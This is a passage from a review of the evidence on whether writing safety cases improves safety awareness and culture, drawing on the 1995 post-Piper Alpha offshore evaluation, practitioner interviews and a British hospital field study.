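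Habli and colleagues object that the form of Graydon's hypotheses leaves out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the form of argument. They also find that his many small hypotheses do not form a coherent account of how safety cases have their effects. Both objections seem fair and are reasons to add to the hypotheses, but a researcher could still test several of them cheaply on volunteers before anyone pays for a study in industry.

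### Two engineers writing about the same pump

Suppose two engineers each write a safety case for the pump. The first begins while the company can still change the battery and alarm, and she does not know what the reviewer thinks of the design. The second begins after the company has told hospitals when they can buy the pump, and he knows his managers want him to conclude that it is safe.

The first engineer is like the participants who learned early that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. She can ask whether ten minutes' warning is enough without embarrassing anyone, and a bigger battery costs little at this stage. The second engineer is like the participants who had already taken a position, except that the company chose his for him. He will probably put more effort into defending the ten-minute figure than into questioning it. Hawkins also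 warns that writing a safety case after development adds to the pressure to show that the system is safe.

The first engineer may lose her advantage once she has submitted an early version under her own name, because she too then has a position to defend. A strict regulator doesn't fully solve the problem. If she knows the regulator likes a particular test, she may simply supply it, much as the advertising staff emphasised what their audience would accept.

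The second engineer could still learn something if he asked the questions that QNX asked. QNX found problems even though its product was already established. It could report them and propose a plan for fixing them later, which makes it easier to admit a fault shortly before a deadline. All of this is extrapolation, because nobody has compared two such engineers.

### From individuals to organisations

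In the accountability experiments, people mostly worked on somebody else's problem for a short time, with little to lose. Writing a safety case can take a team months, and the result may affect their colleagues' bonuses or their own jobs. An experiment can show that a person notices more flaws under certain conditions, but not whether that person tells a manager or whether the manager delays the launch. Lerner (2003) therefore proposes a framework that combines several levels of analysis to predict when accountability helps and when it harms.

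The QNX programmers, for example, already knew that people sometimes skipped the error check, so they would have done well on a test of individual awareness. The company did not know because the programmers had no obvious way to pass a minor worry to anyone who could act on it, and better individual reasoning would not have fixed that.

Short tasks also reveal little about the habits that make up much of a safety culture. A company with many similar sites could study these habits by randomly choosing which sites write their safety cases first. Researchers could then compare hazard knowledge, safety climate and actual decisions at the early sites with those at the sites still waiting. Every site would eventually write a safety case, so the company would not pay for the same work twice. But regulators usually impose the requirement on a whole industry at about the same time, which leaves no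 sites for comparison.

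## Offshore oil and gas: the 1995 survey of managers and workers

British offshore oil and gas companies had to write safety cases for all their existing installations within the same six months, so nobody could compare companies that had them with companies that did not. Two years later, the regulator paid researchers to ask managers and workers what had changed, and the answers are probably the most direct evidence on whether safety cases raise safety awareness.

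### From Piper Alpha to the 1992 regulations

On 6 July 1988, leaking hydrocarbons exploded and burned on Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform. The fire killed 167 people and destroyed the platform. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry, and his report appeared on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations (Barrell, 1992). The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation. Cullen wanted each safety case to show that the operator had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that its safety management system (its formal arrangements for finding, controlling and checking risks) was adequate.

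Mansfield (1992) wrote that Cullen's recommendations were meant to take offshore safety "into a new and more flexible culture", in which operators would largely regulate themselves. *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reported that the government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

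The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 came into force on 31 May 1993. Companies had until 30 November to submit safety cases for their existing platforms and rigs, and HSE received all 216 on time. After 30 November 1995, companies could not legally operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

HSE had planned to evaluate the regulations in late 1997 or 1998. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, was disappointed at having to wait so long, so HSE published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE staff carried out two of its five studies. A team from the University of Aberdeen carried out the other three, which were interviews with managers, a questionnaire for workers and a survey of costs. To encourage frank answers, HSE let the team choose the companies, and the team kept their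 names confidential.

### What the managers reported

Between February and April 1995, the Aberdeen team held 78 interviews in 25 companies. The companies were 21 duty holders (16 oil and gas companies and five drilling companies) and four contractors. At each duty holder, the team tried to interview a board member, an operations manager, a safety manager and an offshore installation manager.

The managers said that safety cases had made managers and workers throughout the industry more aware of risks. They attributed this to people taking part in preparing the safety cases, to risk studies that identified new risks or changed the ranking of known ones, and to companies involving their workers. Supporters of safety cases usually have the first of these reasons in mind. One manager said that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". Most of the managers also thought that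 changes in attitudes, awareness and procedures since Piper Alpha had mattered more than new equipment.

They agreed less about the cause. Nine of the 21 duty holders said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. About seven of these had developed a system in response, and two had changed their existing one. Ten of the other 12 said the Cullen Report was the main influence. One respondent, whose company was already changing how it managed safety, called the regulations a "happy coincidence". Managers in the same company sometimes disagreed about how much effect the regulations had had.

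The division between the nine and the ten is less clear than it looks. Cullen had recommended safety cases, and HSE notes that some companies acted before the regulations existed because they expected them. A company that reorganised in 1991 to prepare for its first safety case could reasonably have credited either the Cullen Report or the safety case. But the report also explained how 167 people had died, and managers who read it might have changed their ways without writing a safety case.

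Most duty holders hired contractors for the quantitative risk assessment, a numerical estimate of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. This was often the only part of the safety case that outsiders prepared, but managers said it was one of the parts that revealed risks they hadn't known about. This gives some support to the worry that outsourcing leaves knowledge with the consultants. Many companies seem to have noticed the problem. They had begun to bring the work in-house, partly because their own specialists understood the operation and would still be there to answer questions later.

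Some managers found it hard to accept a risk assessment that contradicted their own technical judgement. The interviews do not show whether these managers were complacent and needed correcting, or were experienced and right to distrust a crude model.

The most common complaints were about paperwork and a possible return to detailed rules. Drilling companies objected that the regulations were a response to a fire on a production platform and did not suit drilling rigs. One had to write separate safety cases for rigs of identical design. Even so, the researchers found only one company, a driller, that complied reluctantly. They may have missed others, because three smaller companies lacked the management time to take part. Managers thought the bureaucracy burdened small companies most, so those three could well have been less enthusiastic.

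### What the workers knew and felt

Between 20 February and 3 March 1995, the Aberdeen team gave questionnaires to workers on their way offshore, at ten of the twelve heliports that offshore crews regularly used and on flights from Aberdeen to Shetland. It matched the number given out at each place to the passenger traffic, so that the answers would reflect the spread of the workforce. Workers returned 1,102 questionnaires.

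When workers were asked how they felt about their safety now that every installation would need a safety case accepted by HSE, 72% said they were more confident that risks were being managed or reduced. Most of the rest felt no different, and only eight people felt less confident. HSE listed this result among the main findings of its evaluation.

At that time, however, HSE was still assessing most installations' safety cases. By the end of March it had accepted only 89. Many of the workers were therefore expressing confidence in the process before HSE had decided whether to accept their own installation's safety case.

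Their knowledge of that process was uneven. More than 90% recognised a correct definition of a safety case, but nearly a quarter believed that safety cases were instructions from HSE telling companies to make improvements, and more than a fifth thought that HSE was responsible for producing them. This is a basic misunderstanding, since the regulations were meant to make companies work out their own safety argument. It may also have raised confidence, because workers who think the regulator wrote the safety case have an extra reason to trust it. Comparing their confidence with that of workers who knew their employer wrote it would have tested this.

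Workers on each installation elect safety representatives, whom the company must consult about the safety case. These representatives were less likely than other workers to know about this duty, and 19% seemed unaware of it. This may be partly because the group included people who had left the role before the regulations took effect. About a third of the representatives felt inadequately informed about the safety case.

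Few workers had taken an active part in safety case work, and formal training on safety cases was rare. Most heard about them from managers, or in safety meetings and general courses. If people learn about hazards mainly by helping to write the safety case, most of the workforce missed that opportunity. The knowledge results that HSE reports concern safety cases and the law, so they don't show whether workers could name the main hazards on their own platforms.

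More than 80% of workers thought that both managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988. Fewer saw a change over the previous year. This could mean that attitudes changed soon after the disaster, before anyone wrote a safety case, but people would probably also notice less change over one year than over seven. Workers with the most offshore experience, who could best remember the earlier period, were less likely than newer workers to see an improvement.

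The survey also asked about changes since the start of 1993 in how managers ran each installation. Of the workers who had been on their installation for at least a year, 53% had noticed changes. About 70% of the changes people listed had made them feel safer, and many of these were in areas that the regulations covered. The changes that made workers feel less safe were mostly staff cuts and heavier workloads. The Aberdeen team thought the extra procedures and documents required for safety cases might have added to the workload.

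### Costs, risk estimates and the regulator's queries

Nineteen of the duty holders supplied figures for what they had spent, or expected to spend, from 1992 to the end of 1995.

| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| Preparing safety cases | 134.5 |
| Remedial work on installations | 779.6 |
| Safety management systems | 27.5 |
| Safety departments | 14.3 |
| Safety training | 9.9 |
| Permit-to-work systems, which control hazardous jobs | 4.9 |
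| Other | 0.3 |
| Total | 971.0 |

The companies spent nearly six times as much on physical changes as on preparing safety cases. They spent about £202 million on temporary refuges, where a crew can shelter from fire or explosion, and about £120 million on moving or separating living quarters. If the platforms became safer, the new equipment could explain much of the improvement, even if safety awareness did not change. However, preparing a safety case could show a company which equipment it needed.

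Managers' time is the cost that matters most for awareness, if managers learn by working on a safety case, but it was also the hardest to measure. Only six oil companies included the time of managers and senior executives in their figures. The researchers estimated that about £100 million was missing from the industry's total spending on safety after Piper Alpha, mostly because of this omission. They estimated that the safety case regulations had cost the whole industry about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The companies they surveyed could quantify less than £20 million of financial benefits, although all of them said there were considerable benefits they could not measure.

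HSE staff also compared estimated risk before and after remedial work, using 13 safety cases that gave enough figures. The estimates implied about four deaths a year across the 13 installations before the work and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%.

Three old production platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. On one of them, which started up in 1978, each person's estimated annual risk of death fell from 3.9 in 1,000 to 0.83 in 1,000. The highest individual risk, 5.2 in 1,000, was on a small installation that normally has no crew, and it did not fall. Individual installations therefore differed widely from the average. HSE had not formally tested whether the 13 installations represented the industry.

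The figures are also predictions that assume companies would finish work they had only planned. The companies' own staff and contractors calculated them for documents that needed HSE's acceptance. HSE adds that companies were doing some of the work on the three old platforms because of commercial plans. Expected deaths also measure risk rather than culture, since a new fire wall reduces them even if workers don't know it exists.

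The other HSE study covered the regulator's review of safety cases. By the end of March 1995, its assessors had sent companies 588 formal queries about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. HSE then analysed the responses to queries on a limited number of safety cases. About 10% of these queries had led to tangible improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. Another 45% led companies to clarify their argument, and the remaining 45% to supply more information.

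Some of the improvements were substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another promised more heat protection on the route to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig had neither shown that the risks were tolerable nor committed to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. But most queries led to improvements in the safety case rather than the installation.

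HSE argues that the indirect effect of review may be at least as large as the direct effect, because companies that expect a thorough assessment will look for problems and fix them beforehand. This fits the accountability experiments, but HSE acknowledges that it could not easily measure the effect.

Timing was a problem here too. Companies had submitted 13 safety cases for installations still in design, and HSE worried that some had come too late for its comments to much influence the projects. Assessors want detail that becomes available only as a design develops, so a detailed safety case is almost certain to come late.

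### What the evaluation can support

HSE concluded that the regulations appeared to be having a positive effect, particularly by heightening awareness of risk. The best support for this is the managers' accounts, which came from several levels in many companies and included a plausible explanation of how the awareness arose. The managers also criticised the regulations, so they were not simply telling the regulator what it wanted to hear.

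Nobody had measured awareness before the regulations, so respondents had to compare 1995 with their memories of 1988. A disaster in between had also made everyone in the industry realize that safety mattered. Aberdeen researchers had used a similar method to survey offshore workers about the 1989 regulations on safety representatives. If the two surveys had shared some questions, the earlier one might have provided a baseline.

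There was no control group either. Because HSE accepted safety cases gradually, the researchers could have compared workers on installations with accepted safety cases with workers on installations still waiting for acceptance. This would have shown something about the effect of having safety cases accepted, but not about the effect of writing them, because every company had already submitted its safety cases.

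The biggest difficulty is that much else changed at the same time. Companies had to consult safety representatives under the 1989 regulations, fit emergency shutdown valves and deal with a new regulator. The 19 companies in the cost survey spent £465 million on the valves between 1988 and 1992. Some companies were also adopting new quality management methods for business reasons. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* describes operators installing equipment and changing designs before Cullen published his findings. An improvement between 1988 and 1995 could have come from any of these changes, or from the shock of Piper Alpha itself.

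HSE was also evaluating its own regulations. Using an outside team and hiding the companies' names reduced the risk of bias, but HSE commissioned the work and wrote the overall conclusions. Managers were interviewed while HSE was still deciding whether to accept many of their safety cases, which may have discouraged them from calling the exercise worthless.

The 72% result measures confidence, not safety awareness or culture. That confidence could reflect a better understanding of hazards or the false assurance that Rae and Alexander describe. The results reported by HSE cannot show which, because they do not cover workers' knowledge of hazards or what supervisors did when safety delayed production. The Aberdeen team said that a full evaluation of changes in safety management would need documents and evidence of how operations had changed, as well as interviews.

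HSE planned to update the cost figures in 1996 but not to repeat the surveys of managers and workers. A second round could have shown whether the heightened awareness lasted once the first safety cases were finished and memories of Piper Alpha had begun to fade.

The evaluation therefore suggests that many managers believed they and their companies had learned from preparing safety cases, though they also had several other reasons to learn at the time. The evidence on workers is weaker because it shows more confidence and a general impression of greater care, but little about what they understood.

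### Fewer submissions and longer documents

AUPEC published a further evaluation, *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime*, in 1999. In 2004 the Health and Safety Commission judged the requirements fundamentally sound, but new regulations in 2005 ended the requirement for companies to submit an updated safety case every three years. Instead, each installation would have one safety case for its whole life, which the company had to review thoroughly every five years and resubmit when it made a major change.

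HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that the 2005 regulations cut the submissions for a typical production installation from 16 to six over 25 years. This allowed inspectors to spend more time offshore, checking whether companies followed their safety cases. HSE suggests that this prevents a culture of "paper safety" that would weaken real safety. It also describes the new safety case as a living document and less of "an academic exercise to satisfy the regulator". These arguments are reasonable, but HSE supports them by describing the new rules, not by measuring changes in awareness. If people learn by writing safety cases, fewer submissions could also mean fewer chances to learn, especially for staff who arrive after the first one is complete.

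The current regulations date from 2015. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the European Union adopted a directive based largely on the British system, and Britain then had to amend its rules to match. The amendments brought environmental hazards into the safety case and required a company-wide policy on preventing major accidents. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, reviewed the results for HSE using online surveys, workshops and interviews.

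Burger asked whether a safety case was the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore. Among those who answered, 20 of 21 people in the duty holders' survey agreed, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. Support was strong, but the group was small, and trade associations, a safety organisation and HSE had helped to recruit it. Burger also didn't name an alternative in the question, and many respondents had probably spent most of their careers under safety case rules. The one duty holder who disagreed wrote that a company's whole management system controls major hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read".

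Opinions differed more on whether the 2015 changes had improved anything. Ten of 14 inspectors thought the changes had enhanced the safety and environmental regime, but only six of 21 duty holders did, and eight disagreed. Some workshop participants said the new regulations had renewed companies' attention and reduced complacency. Others complained that safety cases had grown, some to more than 1,000 pages, and that their length discouraged workers from reading them. One safety representative found them almost impenetrable for workers. A duty holder said the extra requirements took resources away from real safety improvements. Burger gave little weight to the lone dissenter because so few others had said the same in answer to that question, but workshop participants made much the same complaint. HSE decided to keep the regulations.

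Thompson and Taylor, two consultants who work with safety cases in Aberdeen, had already made this complaint. They describe safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that sit on a shelf after acceptance and are too unwieldy for anyone but regulators and safety specialists. In their view, safety cases were once used to challenge how companies designed and ran their installations, but have drifted towards box-ticking.

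Thompson and Taylor blame much of the safety case's length on the review process. The document has to be self-contained, and HSE's specialists in many fields each look for the detail they need. One might want the size of the opening in a pressure relief valve, and another the settings of electrical protection devices. The rules also add matters such as room temperature and washbasins, which have little to do with explosions. Thompson and Taylor would keep the safety case regime but limit the document to major hazards, with links to the supporting detail. They also suggest a "light" version for the workforce.

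Their evidence is professional experience, and they did not count how many workers read safety cases. But Burger heard a similar account from the companies and safety representatives. If they are right, more thorough review by specialists may lead writers to write safety cases more for the specialists, which makes the documents less useful to the crew. Wilkinson does not mention this drawback in defending British regulators.

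A safety case that nobody reads can still be useful if its writers learned from producing it. But an installation may operate for decades, and later crews can learn from the safety case only if they read it, hear about it or help revise it. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* says that the regular review is meant to give companies, workers and the regulator confidence that the safety case is still sound. The review would provide better evidence of awareness if it also tested whether the crew knew the main hazards.

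A company may not follow its safety case even after it has been accepted. HSE (2025) lists failures to comply, particularly on installations near the end of their lives. It also notes that independent verifiers often confirm only that a company has carried out its checks, not that safety-critical equipment is in good condition.

Wilson (2025) recorded a meeting in November 2025 between the regulator, the industry and the National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers. The union reported that outspoken safety representatives were no longer invited to meetings after asking questions. It was also concerned that agreements attaching financial conditions to safety performance might lead workers to keep quiet about hazards to avoid losing money. The minutes do not show how common either problem is. But whether workers can raise a hazard without being penalised is a better test of safety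 culture than whether they feel confident in the safety case.

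## What engineers and assessors in several industries report

The offshore managers remembered the Piper Alpha disaster, which was a strong reason to think harder about risk with or without a safety case. Engineers in other industries often write safety cases without such a disaster to remember. If they also report learning from the work, Piper Alpha is less likely to be the whole explanation. Many studies of these engineers use the term "assurance case", which covers the same kind of argument for safety, security and other properties.

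### Seven claimed benefits

NASA paid for the best-known study of what practitioners think assurance cases achieve. Its authors had already published a report for the agency in which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields. For the later study, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners about their own experience. They drew out seven claims, which Habli and colleagues list. In slightly simpler words, assurance cases:

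1. succeed where they are suitable;
2. are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
3. allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did;
4. organise information more effectively;
5. deal with modern certification problems;
6. offer an efficient route to certification;
7. provide a practical, robust way to establish due diligence (that the company took reasonable care).

All seven come from the same two sources, the literature and the interviews. Habli and colleagues point out that the literature contained very little systematic empirical work, so it is of little use for checking what the interviewees said. Some interviewees had probably also read it and may have repeated its claims.

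The first claim is hard to refute because a defender can say that any failed project was unsuitable. The sixth claim is hard to assess without knowing what the alternative would have cost.

Only the third claim is directly about responsibility. The seventh concerns responsibility in a narrower, legal sense, since a company that can prove it took care is better protected after an accident. Critics of risk registers worry about this use. The second and fourth claims come closest to safety awareness, because engineers could learn from a fuller or better-organised analysis, but they describe the analysis and not what anyone knows. None of the seven claims measures safety culture, since all of them could be true of a company whose managers still ship the product when a test is missing.

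### What people say they learned

Smaller interview studies give a better idea of how the learning happens. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal agency and two university researchers. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

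Seven of the nine said the clear structure of a safety case helped developers and assessors communicate. One assessor said it let the agency say exactly where a problem lay, so manufacturers could see what regulators were looking for. This is a benefit, but a company could become much better at communicating with its regulator without learning anything new about its product.

Three people described something closer to safety awareness. They said creating and maintaining the safety case made the development team think more rigorously. One of them, a safety analyst with 25 years' experience, described how writing down an argument raises questions: "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" Supporters of safety cases usually propose this mechanism. The other two were the study's only software developers, and their view carries some extra weight because safety arguments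 were not their main job.

The participants also rated each benefit from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Communication and rigorous thinking both averaged 3.86. Help with new kinds of system, for which no rules exist yet, averaged 3.71, and ease of use averaged 3.14. These averages are possible only if fewer than nine people answered, most likely seven. With seven, one person changing a rating by a point would have moved an average by about 0.14, so the order of the benefits means very little.

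Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners from several industries, mainly about how they decide whether to trust an assurance case. Twelve gave compliance as a motive for writing one, and no other motive was more common. This suggests that many safety cases begin because somebody else wants the document, though people can still learn from work they do only because a rule requires it.

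One team in the study found about 25 problems only when it argued against its own safety case. This account closely resembles the one from BlackBerry QNX, and if the interviewee worked there, the two are a single piece of evidence. Otherwise, a second team has found that an ordinary safety case can leave many problems undiscovered until its writers argue against it.

Seven of the 19 also named safety culture as a barrier, which supports the suspicion that a good culture often has to come first.

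*Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (Wilkinson, 2002), a seminar paper by Peter Wilkinson, the regulator who later replied to Leveson, gives two of the most specific examples. In the first, the operator of a 1970s oil platform had added a pipeline from another field. While preparing the safety case, the company realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves. A failure there would have had major consequences, and the company spent about £6 million on modifications. In the second, an operator that saw the regulations coming put its living quarters on a separate structure, connected to the main platform by a 70-metre bridge. It chose that length by predicting the effects of a pipe failure.

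These examples are more useful than general praise because they name a hazard and a change that somebody could verify. In the pipework case, Wilkinson also says when the company noticed the problem. He believes the main benefit comes from preparing the safety case, not from the finished document. But he admits that new equipment is easier to point to than changes in safety culture. He says there is evidence of both, but all his detailed examples are of equipment.

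### How the work becomes paperwork

The broadest comparison of industries is *Using Safety Cases in Industry and Healthcare*, which the Health Foundation, a British charity, published in 2012. It covers cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. The charity's summary lists several possible benefits for hospitals, including structured thinking about risk among clinicians, better communication between professions and making implicit assumptions explicit. It also lists three dangers: safety cases may become a paper exercise, may not reflect everyday practice, and may be written by the wrong people.

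Sujan and colleagues describe the method in a paper based on this review. Between January and March 2011, specialists in each industry carried out quick literature reviews using a common template. Two other experts checked each review, and people from industry and health care then discussed the findings at a workshop. Nobody surveyed a representative group of engineers, so the results are best read as the considered opinion of experts who knew these industries well. Sujan and colleagues also warn that such quick reviews can miss information and introduce bias.

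In the car industry, companies disagreed about what a safety case was for. Some treated it as a store for documents they had produced anyway, while others wanted an argument explaining why those documents showed the car to be safe. The first approach could produce a bulky file that did little more than satisfy the letter of the industry standard. The people compiling it would also learn little, because they could file a test report without asking what it proved.

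In defence, some teams put their effort into maintaining the safety argument instead of keeping the equipment safe. On other teams, nobody used the safety case to change practice, or nobody was allowed to. An engineer on such a team might discover a hazard and become more aware of it, but would also learn that discovering hazards makes no difference. Sujan and colleagues praise the industry for its clear standards and definitions but found both good and bad safety cases there, so clear rules are evidently not enough to ensure good ones.

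Petrochemical safety cases often ran to several hundred pages because companies had to show in detail that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. The reviewers doubted that companies would keep up the effort without pressure from a regulator, and wondered whether the work sometimes distracted staff from running the plant. If writing safety cases reliably changed a company's habits, that pressure should matter less over time, so the reviewers' doubt counts against the stronger claims about safety culture. However, they had no figures on what companies do when the pressure stops.

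Examining hazards and assessing risks does not necessarily improve safety, as the risk workshops for the Australian home insulation programme showed. This counts against a more optimistic argument in the same part of the review, that such work could hardly have anything but a positive effect.

Sujan and colleagues report that companies and regulators who are new to safety cases are more likely to produce and accept documents that are too complex, lack focus and exist mainly to satisfy a rule. Reviewers in several industries also had no clear standard for what makes an argument convincing, and some regulators lacked the staff to examine every case properly. Railways partly addressed these problems by requiring the company that controlled the track to review and approve the train operators' safety cases. That company had good reason to read them carefully because it would suffer from a mistake.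 The arrangement also made the companies deal with each other's risks.

The paper also cites Lord Cullen's view, after Piper Alpha, that a safety case should first assure the company itself that its operations are safe, and only then satisfy the regulator. In most of the failures in the review, satisfying the regulator seems to have displaced that first purpose.

### What a regulator thought a good regime needed

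Wilkinson was working for the Australian government when he gave his seminar paper, and he had seen the British system from the inside. He thought successful regimes shared five features. The operator produces the safety case. The case identifies both the equipment and the management arrangements that are critical to safety. It sets performance standards for them, so that someone can check whether they work. The workforce takes part. And the writers know that a competent, independent regulator will examine the case and can stop the operation.

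He gives two reasons for involving the workforce. Workers know what actually happens on an installation, and those who help to describe how it stays safe can see how their own jobs fit in. They are then more likely to do the right thing because they understand it, without relying on a rule. This is the clearest explanation from any of the practitioners of how a safety case might change culture as well as awareness. But it depends on workers being involved, which British offshore companies mostly failed to achieve, since few of the workers in the 1995 survey had taken an active part.

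Regulators' demands for detail can make safety cases harder for the operator's staff to use. Wilkinson says British inspectors at first pressed for great detail, partly because a vague promise is hard to enforce. The safety cases grew, and some at older nuclear sites contained thousands of separate documents. He thought electronic versions and good summaries had since made them easier to use.

He also describes an offshore gas platform where the main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters. The numerical risk assessment suggested that no changes were necessary, but good engineering practice eventually led to stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and a system to release pressure automatically.

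Inspectors learned not to judge an installation by its safety case. Wilkinson had seen poor safety cases for well-managed installations, and safety cases that made poor installations look better than they were. Researchers would misjudge both kinds of installation if they used the quality of the safety case to measure safety culture.

Wilkinson also gives an example of the older approach, the detailed British rules of 1965 for power presses, the machines that stamp metal. Many people credited these rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, but he believed they would have achieved less without active inspectors. If so, good inspection may improve safety under either detailed rules or safety cases.

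### The people nobody asked

Wilkinson wrote that nearly all managers and most workers at hazardous sites thought safety cases had been very successful. He rightly added that favourable opinions were not enough without independent evidence. But his main evidence was the 1995 offshore evaluation, which also consisted largely of opinions. He still concluded that all the evidence pointed to success.

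Other studies have a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, found through personal contacts and software safety events, and nine agreed. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed people who were easy to reach and left out those who do not use assurance cases. The Health Foundation's team included Tim Kelly of York and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, who had helped to develop the two standard ways of drawing a safety argument. Such people know the subject very well, but their work depends on the method. Few of them would stay in the field if they thought it useless, so interviewing more of them would not remove the bias.

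Their criticisms deserve more trust than their praise, since they had less reason to exaggerate them. Kelly also co-wrote the paper that found no good evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation. The working group of the SCSC, the British club for safety engineers, wrote guidance on topics where members saw weakness or poor practice. Still, specialists tend to complain about things that more investment in the method would fix. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' study, for example, wanted better software tools, closer integration with development and more experienced staff. An engineer who had given up on safety cases might say that a simple list of hazards found the same problems in a tenth of the time, but researchers rarely ask such engineers.

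This testimony can show that the proposed mechanism sometimes operates. If even one company notices unprotected pipework while preparing its safety case, then the work can expose a serious hazard. But the testimony is not evidence of how often this happens, or of whether an ordinary hazard study would have found the same pipework.

The accounts also agree fairly well about the conditions under which people learn from writing a safety case. Seven of Cheng and colleagues' nine participants advised starting early and updating often, and seven advised involving more people, including outside reviewers. Wilkinson and the Health Foundation's reviewers add that people who run the system should help write the case, and that a capable reviewer should read it. Early notice also mattered in the accountability experiments. However, the agreement may partly reflect shared reading, since Cheng and colleagues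 remark that the literature repeats the advice to start early and involve varied experts. They also remark that organisations rarely follow it. If they are right, even supporters would expect people to have learned little from writing most of the safety cases now in use.

People who are new to safety cases have less invested in them. The hospital teams in the field study by Liberati and colleagues (2023) were new to safety cases, and outside researchers could compare what the teams wrote with what their hospitals did about it.

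## The hospital field study

Between 2011 and 2016, clinical teams at nine British hospitals wrote safety cases for parts of their work while social scientists observed them. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the first documented attempt to apply the method to clinical pathways, the sequences of steps in a patient's care.

The hospitals took part in the Safer Clinical Systems programme, which a team at Warwick University developed and the Health Foundation funded. Eight started in 2011. Four of their projects concerned prescribing or medication. The others concerned handovers between day and night staff, handovers of children with complex illnesses, kidney patients who needed surgery, and readmissions of people aged 75 or over. Five of the eight continued with further projects in 2014, and a ninth joined them.

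Each team mapped its pathway, searched it for hazards using methods from other industries, chose risk controls and wrote up the results. The safety case was supposed to include a "safety claim" about how safe the pathway now was, and a "confidence argument" explaining how the team had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. No regulator would read the safety case. Its main audience was the hospital's executives and board, who could ignore it without breaking any safety case rule.

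The evaluators observed the teams for more than 850 hours, held 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases; a fourteenth was never submitted. They could therefore see what people did while writing the safety cases, which the offshore survey could not show. However, these hospitals had chosen to take part. Their staff had protected time and, in the first phase, training, a manual and experts to call. Ordinary hospitals would probably find the work harder. The evaluators had no comparison hospitals and report no measure of safety culture before and after, so any conclusion about culture must rest on what people said and did.

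### What the teams learned

Most team members came to value the work, mainly because it showed them how their hospital really operated. One talked to colleagues along the pathway and found that, even after years in the same hospital, "there's still things you didn't realise actually went on". According to the Health Foundation, teams found hazards new even to people who had worked in an area for some time. The work also legitimised concerns that staff had been working around for years. Similarly, programmers at QNX already knew about a problem but had never thought it worth reporting.

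Looking for evidence could also reveal a mistake. Woodcock, Liberati and Dixon-Woods (2019), in *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement*, report that the team working on readmissions found that its hospital was miscalculating the readmission rate. The figures included people who had not been readmitted and counted others two or three times, so the hospital could hardly have used them to manage the problem well.

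The safety cases ranged from 14 to 360 pages, including appendices. The number of hazards ranged from 5 to 99, with a median of 22 among the 11 documents that gave a usable figure. Liberati and colleagues found that the teams described hazards much better than they argued for safety. None could make a clear safety claim and support it with a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Some listed their project's activities instead of a claim. One participant called the document "a really good repository for all the stuff we've done" but doubted that people used it to prove the pathway was safe.

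The teams learned by mapping pathways, questioning colleagues and listing hazards, all of which a hospital could do without writing a safety argument. They mostly failed to produce the argument itself, which is what distinguishes a safety case from a hazard log. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that structured hazard analysis raises safety awareness, but much weaker evidence that writing a safety argument does.

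The arguments were weak for several reasons. The teams were new to the method, and some were still unsure in the second phase what a safety case should contain. They also struggled to decide where a pathway began and ended, since each involved dozens of technologies and procedures that affected one another. Some teams had found that their pathway was unsafe, so they could not argue for its safety.

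A company that needs permission to operate could hardly submit such a document. The hospital teams needed no permission, and some hoped that an alarming safety case would win them attention and money from senior management. This reversal of the usual incentive may have protected them from the confirmation bias that worries Leveson, but it also gave them a reason to exaggerate hazards. Their candour is poor evidence of how candidly people would write if a regulator could stop their work.

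### From 99 hazards to the boardroom

The team that found 99 hazards was studying patients with end-stage kidney failure. The project began at Southmead Hospital in Bristol in October 2011 and ran for two years, according to the Health Foundation's *Safer Clinical Systems* page. The team looked particularly at how clinicians shared and handed over care when these patients needed an operation. It ranked the hazards and worked out ways to deal with them.

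The evaluators do not name hospitals, but one safety case they describe must be this one, because its team had found 99 ways in which their pathway could fail. The team reported that reliability was still lower than acceptable and that the pathway needed radical redesign. After two years of work, they knew far more about the dangers to their patients but had concluded in writing that they had not brought them under control.

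One failed remedy, probably from the same project, shows how this could happen. The team wanted more patients to arrive in the operating theatre with a completed care plan. This required making documents available on the hospital's computer system, but the team gave up because the hospital did not know whether it would renew its IT contract. The share of patients with a complete plan still rose from 65% to 78%. Woodcock and colleagues note that it is hard to attribute this rise to the project. If the computer work had gone ahead, the same rise might have been mistaken for evidence that it had succeeded.

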